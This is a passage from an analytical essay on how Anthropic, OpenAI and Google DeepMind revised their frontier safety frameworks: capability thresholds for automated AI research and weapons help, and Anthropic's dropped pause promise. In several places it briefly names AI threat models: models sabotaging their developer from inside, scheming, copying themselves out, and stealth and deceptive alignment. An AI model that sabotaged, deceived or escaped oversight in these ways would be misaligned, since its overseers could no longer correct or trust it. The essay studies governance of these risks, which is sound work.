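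The removal of "unknown unknowns" is harder to interpret, because OpenAI gave no reason for it. The company may have thought the new risk assessment was a better way to do the same job. But a list meant to include every catastrophe OpenAI could foresee needs someone to keep looking for gaps, and a list of risks that have met five criteria doesn't need this in the same way. If OpenAI did rethink the purpose of its framework, this removal is as good a sign of it as the removal of persuasion.

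## Thresholds rewritten inside a category that stays

Most capability thresholds are written in words rather than numbers. In 2026 Anthropic changed one by replacing "significantly help" with "functionally substitute for", and nobody can tell whether that edit raised or lowered the threshold without applying both wordings to particular models.

### Where the frameworks use numbers

Anthropic's early versions did contain figures, but most of them governed testing. Under version 1.0, Anthropic had to test again whenever effective compute grew fourfold, or after three months of improvements to a model since its main training run. A fourfold increase means that the new model performs as if Anthropic had trained the old one with four times the computing power, even if some of the gain came from better algorithms. Anthropic also had to keep a buffer of 6× effective compute between its current model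 and a dangerous one. Because the buffer was larger than the increase that triggered new tests, a model that passed one round should still have been below the dangerous level at the next.

In version 2.0, Anthropic kept the 4× compute trigger for testing, extended the three-month testing interval to six months, and dropped the 6× safety buffer. It had found that quarterly testing left its teams too little time to improve the tests, and that nobody could yet predict a buffer with confidence. Anthropic also admitted that it had finished its latest round of testing three days late and had not designed its tests in one field to establish the buffer. It has since dropped the 4× trigger too. Under version 3.4, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a regular schedule, and analyses a newly released model separately if it judges the model "significantly more capable" than those it has already covered.

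The numbers in a threshold rarely define its most important word. In version 2.1, Anthropic measured a model's help with CBRN weapons against the online resources available in 2023, for attackers with funding and up to a year. The help had to be significant, but Anthropic wrote that it was uncertain how to choose a specific level. It kept a private list of the capabilities that would count, which it planned to share with bodies such as government AI safety institutes. Anthropic could therefore have changed its working threshold by editing that list, without publishing a new version.

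Version 3.0 omits the comparison with 2023 from its row on existing chemical and biological weapons. Without a fixed point of comparison, an equally capable model may look less helpful each year as the internet and rival models improve. Anthropic also added that the weapons must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". A nerve agent that could kill everyone in one room would have counted under version 2.1 but probably does not now.

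### Automated AI research in five wordings

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for AI research more often than any other. It listed the risk in October 2024 and has changed the wording four times since.

| Version | What reaches the threshold | Effect of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Automating an entry-level remote researcher's work, or causing "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | First wording |
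| 2.1, March 2025 | The same two abilities, as separate thresholds | Nothing enters or leaves; acceleration calls for stronger security |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Shuts out a model that can replace a junior researcher but do no more |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Replacing all of Anthropic's research staff, or doubling the rate of AI progress compared with the rate expected without AI's help | Lets in full replacement without a doubling, and a doubling that Anthropic only expects; shuts out a mere doubling of researchers' productivity |
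| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.1, but the new rate must also be double the fastest sustained rate of the past | Shuts out steady progress that depends on AI |

The split in version 2.1 produced the only large number in the series. Anthropic defined "dramatic acceleration" as two years of average progress in one, measured by the effective training compute of the world's most capable model, whoever built it. It estimated that between 2018 and 2024 computing power grew 4.2× a year, better algorithms contributed a further 2.8×, and improvements after the main training run contributed 3×, which multiply to about 35× a year. Two years at that rate give 35 × 35, or 1,225×, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000×.

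That figure is less exact than it looks, because the calculation squares the 3×, which Anthropic called an informal estimate. If the true value had been 2×, the trigger would have been about 550×, and at 4× it would have been about 2,200×.

In May 2025 Anthropic changed its account of the danger but left the threshold unchanged. In version 1.0, it had worried that someone might steal a model and use it to speed up a malicious AI programme. In the changelog for version 2.2, it explained that the threat models for automating a junior researcher "generally do not depend on model weight theft" and instead involve AI systems sabotaging the company from inside. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical commentary on version 2.0, had objected that the policy did not address scheming or models that copy themselves out of the company. The objection was a little too strong, since Anthropic already expected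 to require an argument about misaligned goals, but the company's later explanation moved closer to the critic's view.

Version 3.0 made the largest change to coverage. Under version 2.2, a model that could do everything a new junior researcher does, and nothing more, would have reached the threshold. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with one for AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of "large, top-tier teams". Anthropic's new row on sabotage still covers some junior-level models, because it applies to systems with only moderate abilities if people rely on them heavily. But neither row would now cover a model that replaces junior staff without having enough access to do irreversible damage.

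Anthropic's April rewrite addressed an ambiguity that readers had noticed. A model that "could compress two years" of progress into one might double the pace of AI progress or double the productivity of researchers. Anthropic explained that it meant the pace of progress, and that the edit did not significantly change the substance of the policy. In its changelog, however, the company acknowledged that the edit "involves some substantive changes" to reflect what it had intended.

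One of those changes is that version 3.1 compares current progress with the pace Anthropic would expect if AI had made no significant contribution to research, instead of the fixed 2018 to 2024 pace used in version 3.0. Anthropic has to estimate the new baseline because nobody can observe it. It also added a way to reach the threshold without any doubling, which applies if models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

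Another change is that version 3.1 counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company determined that it had met the threshold based on what it expected. The threshold had not been met on observation alone, so counting expected doublings changed the outcome.

### What it takes to double the rate of progress

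Anthropic explains the doubling with an example in which companies ordinarily train their models with three times as much computing power each year, and better algorithms make that power three times as effective. Effective compute then grows 3 × 3 = 9× in one year and 9 × 9 = 81× in two. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of growth into one, so effective compute would have to grow 81× in a year rather than 18×.

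Effective compute doubles about every 3.8 months if it grows 9× a year, and about every 1.9 months if it grows 81× a year.

In this example, if AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress but chips arrived at the usual pace, the total would be 3 × 9 = 27×, well short of 81×. Reaching 81× would require algorithms to contribute 27×, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one. Making each researcher twice as productive might achieve even less than doubling the pace, because researchers also have to wait for experiments to run. In the same footnote, Anthropic warns that doubling inputs "does not necessarily double the rate of progress".

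The 81× and the 1,000× of version 2.1 both describe two years of progress made in one, so the smaller figure does not mean that Anthropic cut its threshold by more than nine tenths. The figures differ because the 1,000× is based on an estimate of the real rate of progress, including improvements after the main training run, while the 81× is based on round numbers that Anthropic chose for illustration.

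### Why steady progress does not count

The wording of version 3.1 left one case unsettled. Suppose chips become scarce, so that effective compute would grow only 3× a year without AI's help, but AI keeps growth at 9×. AI has then doubled the rate of progress compared with a world without it, because effective compute triples twice a year instead of once, yet progress is no faster than before.

Under version 3.4, this case no longer meets the threshold. Progress must now also be twice as fast as the fastest rate that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. In the example that means 81×, so steady growth of 9× falls far short. Anthropic also tightened the condition about future progress. Under version 3.1, it was enough that the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration", while under version 3.4 the trend must seem likely to.

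Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, which then speeds up research further. If AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, the existing trend may continue. This reason fits Anthropic's 2024 concern that AI progress might outrun the company's ability to evaluate new risks. At a steady 9× a year, testers have as much time between model generations as before.

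The rewritten threshold is less suited to the danger of theft. How much a stolen model would help a rival depends on what the model can do, which a chip shortage at Anthropic doesn't change. A government with plenty of chips might use the stolen model to speed up its own progress sharply while Anthropic's stayed level. Anthropic's recommendations for this threshold include protecting models from theft by such governments, yet under version 3.4 a model might never trigger them because its owner was short of chips. The rule about replacing all the research staff doesn't depend on the trend, so it partly solves this problem, but only for a very capable model.

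### Scarce experts and novel weapons

In version 3.3 (May 2026), Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", and version 3.4 keeps the new text. The earlier threshold was whether a model could significantly help people such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" make and use weapons that might do far more damage than COVID-19. The new one starts from Anthropic's view that what prevents such attacks today is a shortage of people who know how to carry them out.

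A model now reaches the threshold if it can replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programmes. Without the model, or with only the best AI of 2023, this team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred such specialists. With it, the team could manage everything from designing the weapon to releasing it. The weapon need only be capable of consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19.

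The rewrite therefore moved the bar in both directions, as a few imaginary models show.

| What the model can do | Versions 3.0 to 3.2 | Versions 3.3 and 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Saves an expert team months of work on a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but cannot replace the specialist they lack | Reaches the threshold | Does not |
| Replaces the specialist for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 | Does not | Reaches the threshold |
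| Replaces the specialist in designing a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but not in releasing it | Probably reaches the threshold | Does not |
| Replaces the specialist at every step for a weapon far worse than COVID-19 | Reaches the threshold | Reaches the threshold |

Whether Anthropic loosened or tightened its policy depends on which of these models it builds first. A model that speeds up part of the work seems likely to come before one that can do all of it, so in the near term the change probably leaves more models below the threshold. But Anthropic now counts pandemics on the scale of COVID-19, which the old wording excluded.

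The new wording also resembles an older one. In version 2.1, Anthropic defined its threshold for helping state weapons programmes as lifting a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state programme. It dropped that comparison in version 3.0 and returned to something close to it three months later. Howlett and Cashore ask whether a series of changes keeps going in one direction, and this one fairly clearly reversed in part.

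### OpenAI's four levels become two

The beta version of OpenAI's framework graded each risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical. In version 2, OpenAI dropped Low and Medium, saying it had "streamlined" the levels into two thresholds that correspond to specific commitments.

Abolishing the Medium grade did not free any model from a restriction, because OpenAI could already release models graded Medium. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that High and Critical were the levels that triggered a response in the old framework too. Readers did lose some information, because the new framework does not distinguish between models below High. Under the old one, a move from Low to Medium in persuasion, for example, showed that the ability was growing well before it became a reason to hold a model back.

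The commentary's greater concern is where OpenAI put the remaining thresholds, especially the one for cybersecurity, because by its account no other category triggers safeguards against misalignment. If OpenAI set the High threshold for cyberattacks too high, it would also be late in guarding against models that act against their developers, a danger the cybersecurity category doesn't name.

### Google DeepMind's lesser grade of harm

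Google DeepMind revised its thresholds in two steps. In September 2025, Flynn and colleagues announced that the company had "sharpened" its definitions of Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. They added that it also applies safeguards before a model reaches a CCL. Reserving CCLs for the gravest threats leaves more risks below them, and in April 2026 the company introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which cover some of these risks, where the harm is significant but not severe.

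One of the two TCLs is for CBRN weapons. It covers the same attackers as the CCL, those with low to medium resources, and the same "reference scenarios", which Google does not describe in the framework. The main difference is the size of the harm, which is "significant" for the TCL and "severe" for the CCL. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a largely favourable analysis, calls it good practice to act on a risk before it becomes severe, but asks Google to explain how the two levels of harm differ. Until it does, Google can choose between them after seeing what a model can do.

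That choice affects how Google manages the risk. Google assesses the risk that remains after safeguards at both kinds of level, but only a CCL also requires a safety case. Google recommends a level of security for each CCL but not for the TCLs. It runs early warning evaluations for both, but only CCLs have alert thresholds that prompt a response plan in advance. Google also reports on the two separately, at least for CBRN weapons. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about five pages to the CCL assessment for these weapons and about one to the TCL assessment.

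Google turned the lower of its two February 2025 deceptive alignment thresholds into the other TCL, "Stealth and Situational Awareness". The ability is much the same, but Google now treats it as a source of significant harm, and in this area treats only models that accelerate or automate AI research as sources of severe harm. The higher of the old thresholds has no counterpart in version 3.1.

Google now promises to periodically assess models that reach the TCL, including the risks from using them internally, and to add safeguards if it finds the risk unacceptable. A defender could say that this replaces an exploratory idea with a working procedure, but Google may still accept the risk if it judges a model "very unlikely" to have the inclinations that would make it dangerous. The analysis of version 3.1 describes this TCL as arguably the most important one to get right, and criticizes its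 definition as vague and unclear about which tests would show that a model had reached it.

Google's thresholds for AI research can be compared directly with Anthropic's. A model reaches Google's acceleration level when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has sped up substantially from historical rates. Steady progress would not count under this level or under Anthropic's version 3.4, but Google's also requires that the acceleration has already happened. Google's automation level covers a model that can do the work of "any team" at Google that is improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost as the people. "Any team" could mean a single team or every team, and the second could take years longer to reach.

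### Better understanding or a moved line

Companies tend to rewrite a threshold as their models get close to it. This may be innocent, since vague wording becomes a problem only when somebody has to apply it. When Anthropic first wrote about accelerating AI research, nobody had to decide whether steady progress counted, because no model was close enough for the answer to matter. But a company that wanted to avoid the consequences of a threshold would also rewrite it at that point, so the timing doesn't show which explanation is right.

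The direction of the changes is more useful, because a company that is learning should sometimes find that its old wording was too lax. Anthropic's record on AI research is mixed. It made the threshold harder to reach when it dropped the junior researcher test and when it excluded steady progress, but easier to reach when it agreed to count a doubling that it expected and had not yet seen. Its rewrite on novel weapons made that threshold harder to reach in some ways and easier in others.

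Reasons also help if they are specific enough for an outsider to dispute. Anthropic explains steady progress by describing a case, judging it and saying why, so a critic can reply with the example of the stolen model. The reason "to better track the threat model of concern" is much harder to dispute because it doesn't identify what was wrong with the old wording.

Anthropic's removal of the junior researcher threshold in version 3.0 is the hardest change to see as innocent. Two weeks earlier, the company had conceded that it was struggling to show that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of that threshold. The changelog gives no separate reason for the removal, whereas when Anthropic demoted its replication threshold in 2024, it said it no longer thought those abilities were dangerous enough at that level. But Anthropic had already begun to publish sabotage reports on models like Opus 4.6, and it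 kept sabotage as a concern in a new row. It may therefore have concluded that the danger was sabotage, and that comparing a model with a junior employee was a poor way to assess it. That would be a better understanding of the same danger, but it would not explain why the other dangers of automated research should start only with large teams.

The July rewrite looks less suspicious in hindsight, because although it raised the threshold, Anthropic announced four months later that it had met the new wording. METR had access to private data, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from 15 July, a week after the rewrite took effect, had already crossed the threshold. This is only weak evidence of good faith, since a company can move a threshold and still reach it. OpenAI offers a clearer comparison, because it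 classified Astra as Critical for cybersecurity without first revising its framework.

The best evidence would be an assessment of the same model under both the old and new wordings. After version 3.0, Anthropic no longer had to say whether a model could replace a junior researcher, so readers can't tell when its models passed that point, or whether they already had. If the company had kept reporting results under the old wording for a year, readers could have seen which models were allowed only because of the rewrite and judged whether they were dangerous. Dated internal drafts would also help by showing whether staff proposed a new wording before or after they saw the test results.

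## Changes to what a company promises to do

The decision rule is the part of a frontier safety framework most like a governing variable, because it sets how much danger the company will accept and what it will give up to avoid more. Anthropic's rule limited the risk from its own models until February 2026, when version 3.0 of its framework dropped that limit. Anthropic now promises a smaller set of safeguards regardless of what its rivals do, and recommends the rest for the whole industry.

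### The promise to pause

Williams and Freund write that from 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Under version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic had to show that a model was comfortably below a threshold, or else treat the model as having crossed it and apply the ASL-3 safeguards. If these were not ready, Anthropic could substitute quicker measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking answers in one field or moving the weights to an isolated network. If that also failed, it would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one, or delete the weights if it could not protect them. It would also pause the training of any new model that was at least as capable until it had met the ASL-3 Security Standard. Training could then resume even if the protections against misuse by customers were unfinished.

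Anthropic's promise always had an exception, which version 2 widened. Williams and Freund report that under version 1.0 the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was so reckless that it was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. A footnote in version 2 extended the exception to cases where another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic could then lower its own requirements, because the extra risk from its models would be small. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger, including its own part in it, and press the US government to act.

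In May 2025 Anthropic also weakened its ASL-3 Security Standard by no longer requiring protection against "sophisticated insiders". These were people who had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic reasoned that an attack on the scale it feared would need many people to have an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. The change fits single-loop learning because it left the rule itself in place, although Anthropic changed that rule nine months later.

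### What Anthropic promises now

In version 3.0, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and its plans fall further short of those recommendations as models become more dangerous. For existing chemical and biological weapons, the company expects its ASL-3 protections to meet its own recommendation. For novel weapons, it promises protections at least that strong over a wider range of uses, but recommends security that could probably keep out state-backed thieves. For automated research, it plans ambitious security projects, central records of all critical development work, and systematic checks on how Claude behaves, but adds that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced". Version 2.2 would have required at least security against state-level thieves for a model that dramatically accelerated AI research.

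Anthropic's new Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for its safety work. Anthropic calls the goals "ambitious but achievable" and will grade its own progress, but they are not hard commitments. The company says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it has failed to reach it. By April 2026, it had met two of the goals, one of which was to launch security projects. Launching them is a modest achievement, since they may still fail, and Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

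The Risk Reports are meant to make up for some of what Anthropic no longer promises. Each must describe the absolute risk from the company's models, the risk that remains after safeguards. Anthropic may still go ahead on the basis of marginal risk, the risk its models add to what other companies' models already pose. If it does so and judges the industry's overall risk to be high, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major part in the decision, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on its policy.

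Anthropic must get an outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions. Since version 3.2, the Trust can also request a review. Williams and Freund welcome the reports, particularly because they cover models used only inside the company, but point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

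Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving highly capable models, which it now defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs. It will also make a "significant effort" to match any single safeguard that works better than its own and costs no more, though it won't necessarily delay to do so.

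Williams and Freund observe that this reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. It now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals are careful or far behind. With perfect information, the two rules might often lead to the same decision. But Anthropic admits that in many cases it won't know enough about its competitors to tell which situation applies. That uncertainty would have kept the strong safeguards in place under the old rule, but it leaves Anthropic free to continue under the new one. Because the promise to match careful competitors applies only if "all" of them are careful, a single careless one releases Anthropic from it.

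### Arguments in place of ASLs

In version 3.0, Anthropic also stopped using ASLs to set the safeguards for future models. It had found a list of controls "overly rigid", and it now specifies what a developer should be able to argue and which attackers the argument must cover. On novel weapons, for example, a developer should argue that using its products or stealing its weights will not make attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

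Anthropic had begun moving in this direction by October 2024, when it made its ASL-3 requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused". By version 2.2, meeting the ASL-3 Deployment Standard meant satisfying seven criteria, several of which called for arguments, such as a compelling case that the company had mapped the ways an attacker might misuse the model. Anthropic had never clearly defined ASL-4, so the list of requirements it dropped was mostly unwritten. It also dropped the obligation to write those requirements before training a model that needed them.

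There is a good case for having companies argue that their controls work instead of following a list. A company can install every control on an outdated list and still be in danger, but to make an argument it has to explain why its controls work against a particular attacker. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, defends this approach in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post giving his own views. He compares it to drug regulation, in which a developer may choose how to show that a product is safe but must address certain topics.

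A drug regulator can refuse to approve a drug, but no such body governs the AI industry yet, so Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer judge their own company's case. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument, and says the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. An outsider could check fairly easily whether Anthropic had installed a listed control, but would need expertise, and often confidential evidence, to check whether an argument is strong.

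### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic's main reason for dropping the promise is a collective action problem, a situation in which no one can secure a good result by acting alone. The argument has three steps:

1. The total risk of an AI catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do.
2. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit.
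3. So a promise to keep one company's absolute risk low aims at the wrong quantity, and keeping it could make the world less safe.

Total risk depends on every developer, and developers respond to one another, so Anthropic can't treat its rivals' behaviour as fixed. Williams and Freund note that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and worry that some will use its example to weaken their own promises without adding anything like a Risk Report. If they do, the revision would increase the total risk that Anthropic wants to reduce. Karnofsky replies that companies are more likely to copy what a rival visibly does than the wording of its policy, and he hopes they will feel pressure to match the quality of Anthropic's reports. He also thinks regulators should know that companies do not plan to take the most burdensome measures alone, since this is true regardless of what they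 write in their policies.

Critics have two reasons to doubt the prediction that a lone pause would put the least careful companies in front. First, a company that keeps up with a reckless rival by taking the same risks is no longer careful, so the world gains little from having it in the lead. This objection applies only partly to Anthropic, which has kept its existing protections, but it grows stronger as the safeguards that Anthropic merely recommends become the ones that matter. Second, Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal that the danger was serious, and could have moved others to act. They think that calling the risk unacceptable in a Risk Report while defending a release would not have the same effect.

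Karnofsky expects a pause to have the opposite effect in today's politics. Anthropic would "look deluded and over-alarmist", he writes, while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He argues that a company with a good chance of winning a race is better placed to propose that everybody stop. He also rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which every participant would prefer a joint slowdown, because he believes some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. He may be right, but he doesn't name these companies, so readers can't check the claim.

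Both sides agree that government action would be better than one company pausing alone, but they disagree about whether Anthropic is doing enough to bring it about. Williams and Freund argue that a company which blames a collective action problem should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation. Other critics say that political will depends partly on what leading developers tell the public, so Anthropic shouldn't treat its absence as something outside the company's control. Anthropic can point to its Roadmap, which includes proposals for rules that tighten as risk increases. One critic also asked why existing law didn't already solve the problem, since the European Union's code of practice tells companies to proceed only if they find a model's systemic risks acceptable. That is a fair challenge to the claim that regulators have made no such demand. But each company sets its own criteria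 for acceptable risk, so the code may not restrain the careless rival in Anthropic's argument.

### Who answers for the total

The last step, from total risk to marginal risk, has a flaw. Suppose five companies each sell a model that could guide a terrorist group through making a weapon, and the chance of an attack is 5 percent a year as long as at least one such model is on sale. If one company withdraws its model, the group uses another and the chance stays at 5 percent, so each company's marginal risk is zero. Yet if all five withdrew, the chance would fall to zero. A company that answers only for its marginal risk may therefore answer for none of the danger that the models create together.

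Anthropic has a partial reply, because it still measures absolute risk. Its Risk Reports must acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total. In the example, all five companies would at least have to admit that their models were dangerous, which might help a government to act. But Anthropic is no longer obliged to stop when it finds such a risk.

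The argument is also stronger for some dangers than for others. A terrorist who can't use Claude may well use a rival's model. But if Anthropic's own model sabotaged the training of its successor, no rival's model could have done the same, so the marginal risk would be close to the absolute risk. Careless rivals are therefore a much weaker excuse when the danger is misalignment inside the company. They might still justify going ahead if Anthropic's safety research was valuable enough, but that argument is about benefits and needs separate evidence.

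Karnofsky gives another reason for the change: he thinks the old policy distorted Anthropic's assessment of risk by making it harder to be honest inside the company. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within about two years. He saw no plausible way to have the expected safeguards ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or making a comparable sacrifice, so finding that a model had crossed a threshold would have had severe consequences for the company. Williams and Freund likewise say that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare thresholds crossed.

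This is close to what Argyris and Schön call a defensive routine. Removing the penalty may make unwelcome findings easier to discuss, but it also gives a company less reason to reduce a high risk, because the company can announce the risk and continue.

### Whether it was ever a promise

Some critics object more to Anthropic breaking its old rule than to the new one. They say Anthropic employees repeatedly told them the policy bound the company, and that people relied on it when they chose their careers. They argue that Anthropic could have written into the policy that its promise depended on other companies, if it meant that. Karnofsky answers that the company could always revise the policy, that it had warned it might drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones, and that he has seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom. But he grants that it was easy to get the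 impression that the promise was binding, and wishes the original policy had not given that impression so strongly. Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct it.

The footnote about rivals is a weaker defence than it appears, because it let Anthropic lower its safeguards only if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, with one developer pausing while others continued, had "not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore replaced the rule before it needed the exception. When asked why Anthropic had not waited, Karnofsky said that waiting would not obviously have been wrong, but that on balance he preferred to act early.

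Williams and Freund consider three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and paused when the time came, but it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, but it would have been tempted to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not. Or it could drop the promise openly and add other measures. They think this third option was best, although their first reaction was negative and they still believe the change makes an unacceptably risky release more likely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also prefers breaking the promise openly to breaking it silently, especially through a quiet edit just before a release. However, he says the change leaves Anthropic making decisions based on whether its own arguments seem reasonable to it.

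In April 2026, Anthropic replied to readers that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. By version 3.4, it said it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. "Consider" is near the bottom of Zhu's ranking of verbs, and any company can consider a pause without a policy.

### Rivals in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's rules

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, published ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, allows the company to adjust the safeguards it requires if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable protections. OpenAI must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

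These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's old footnote, which set no minimum. But OpenAI's minimum is only as high as the safeguards of the rival that triggered the clause. If that rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk may not prevent this, because once a dangerous model is freely available, another adds little risk.

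OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", among other factors, when deciding whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient. The clause's three conditions do not apply to that decision, so a careless rival could affect a release without OpenAI publicly acknowledging it.

Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to Anthropic's reasoning. Google states that its use of some safeguards would protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". This is the first step of Anthropic's argument, applied to particular safeguards. Google responds by making other companies' practices part of its test of acceptable risk, rather than by recommending those safeguards to others while promising less itself. For misuse, it may count the existence of equally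 capable, poorly protected public models as a reason to think its own release adds little risk. It may also accept security below its recommended level if this matches what other companies apply to similar models.

For models that can automate or accelerate AI research, the factors Google lists for judging safeguards on use include the safeguards' effectiveness and the model's own tendencies, but not rivals' models. Leaving rivals out makes sense if the danger from a misaligned model is mostly specific to its developer, though Google doesn't give this reason. Google still allows comparison with rivals' models when judging security.

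| | Starting point | What rivals' conduct can change | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2 | Full safeguards for each threshold | Anthropic may lower them if a rival is about to pass a threshold unprotected | Must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| Anthropic 3.4 | Anthropic's own plan | Anthropic will delay to strengthen them if it is clearly ahead, or if all relevant rivals are safe | Needs clear or strong evidence about rivals |
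| OpenAI 2 | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk | OpenAI may lower them if a rival's dangerous system lacks comparable ones | No meaningful rise in overall risk; public acknowledgement; more protective than that rival |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 | Safeguards that make the remaining risk acceptable | Google may find the risk of misuse more acceptable if similar public models have few safeguards | None specific to the comparison |

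All three companies therefore allow for marginal risk. Unlike the other two, Anthropic normally makes its promises depend on what rivals do, and it has explained why at length.

### A new aim, a lower one, or neither

On Karnofsky's account, the rewrite changed only the means. He helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and says they had three goals: to push companies to build safeguards, try out practices that regulators could adopt, and build agreement about the risks. He says a voluntary pause without regulation was not a core goal. If so, the promise to pause was what Hall would call an instrument, and Anthropic's decision to replace it with public goals and reports that serve the same ends would be a second-order change.

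Hall's own method supports the opposite conclusion. He judged Callaghan's ministers by what they held themselves responsible for, not by the instruments they used, and one can judge Anthropic the same way. Under version 2.2 it held itself responsible for keeping the risk from its own models below an acceptable level, whereas under version 3.0 it holds itself responsible for carrying out its plan, reporting the risk and explaining why the benefits justify it. A model with an unacceptable risk and enormous medical benefits would have failed under version 2.2 but could pass under version 3.0. Anthropic had weighed benefits before, but only when it set the standards, which then applied to every model regardless of its particular benefits.

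That replaces a limit on risk with a balance between reducing risk and meeting business goals, which changes the order of the company's priorities. Karnofsky says he wants "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain" because overly burdensome policies provoke a backlash, not because he values business goals in themselves. Staying at the frontier was always part of Anthropic's strategy, but the new rule no longer puts limiting risk first, as the old one did unless the company invoked its exception.

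The rewrite also has the other features of double-loop learning that can be seen in a text. Anthropic published an assessment of what it had expected in 2023 and which expectations had failed. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act together, but its test results were too ambiguous to persuade anyone. Models passed the quick biology tests, but this didn't prove they were dangerous, and a long laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Anthropic then explained why it preferred a different kind of promise. None of the other revisions by the three companies connects a changed aim to a failed expectation so openly.

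It is also a lowered aim. Argyris regarded his consultants' proposal to promise less as an evasion, because they never examined their own work. In its assessment, Anthropic puts much of the blame on immature testing and an unfavourable political climate, but it also admits that its thresholds were more ambiguous than it had anticipated. Karnofsky says it was a mistake to imagine a single line at which risk would become both serious and obvious. Both examined their own work more than the consultants did. In the theory, this kind of learning can lead to a less demanding aim, and here it did, at least for what Anthropic requires of itself.

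A third possibility is that no governing variable changed. Williams and Freund already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, and Mowshowitz approves of the description that the company "stopped pretending" to have such limits. If they are right, the promise to pause was part of Anthropic's espoused theory but never its theory-in-use, and the rewrite brought the policy's wording closer to the company's practice. The employees who told outsiders that the policy was binding presumably believed it, so different people in the company may have been working from different theories.

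Argyris would ask whether Anthropic has opened its new assumptions to testing, and it partly has. Readers can compare successive Risk Reports, check the Roadmap's goals and see whether rivals copy either document. Anthropic's most important assumption is that pausing unilaterally would make the world less safe. This is much harder to check because Anthropic hasn't said what evidence would change its mind. Karnofsky accepts that a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, and he has described what he thinks they are in a private document. He has little confidence that anyone could turn such circumstances into a sound commitment, but he could publish them without making them binding, so his doubt is a poor reason to keep them private. Critics could then dispute the conditions before they arose and later see whether Anthropic had recognised them.

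## What prompts a revision

Double-loop learning begins with an error, so a company that has questioned its aims should be able to point to something it failed to foresee. A company might revise its framework because of a test result, an incident, a new law, or a change in what its rivals do. OpenAI lists much the same reasons for reassessing its *Frontier Governance Framework* in the document itself.

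### Test results

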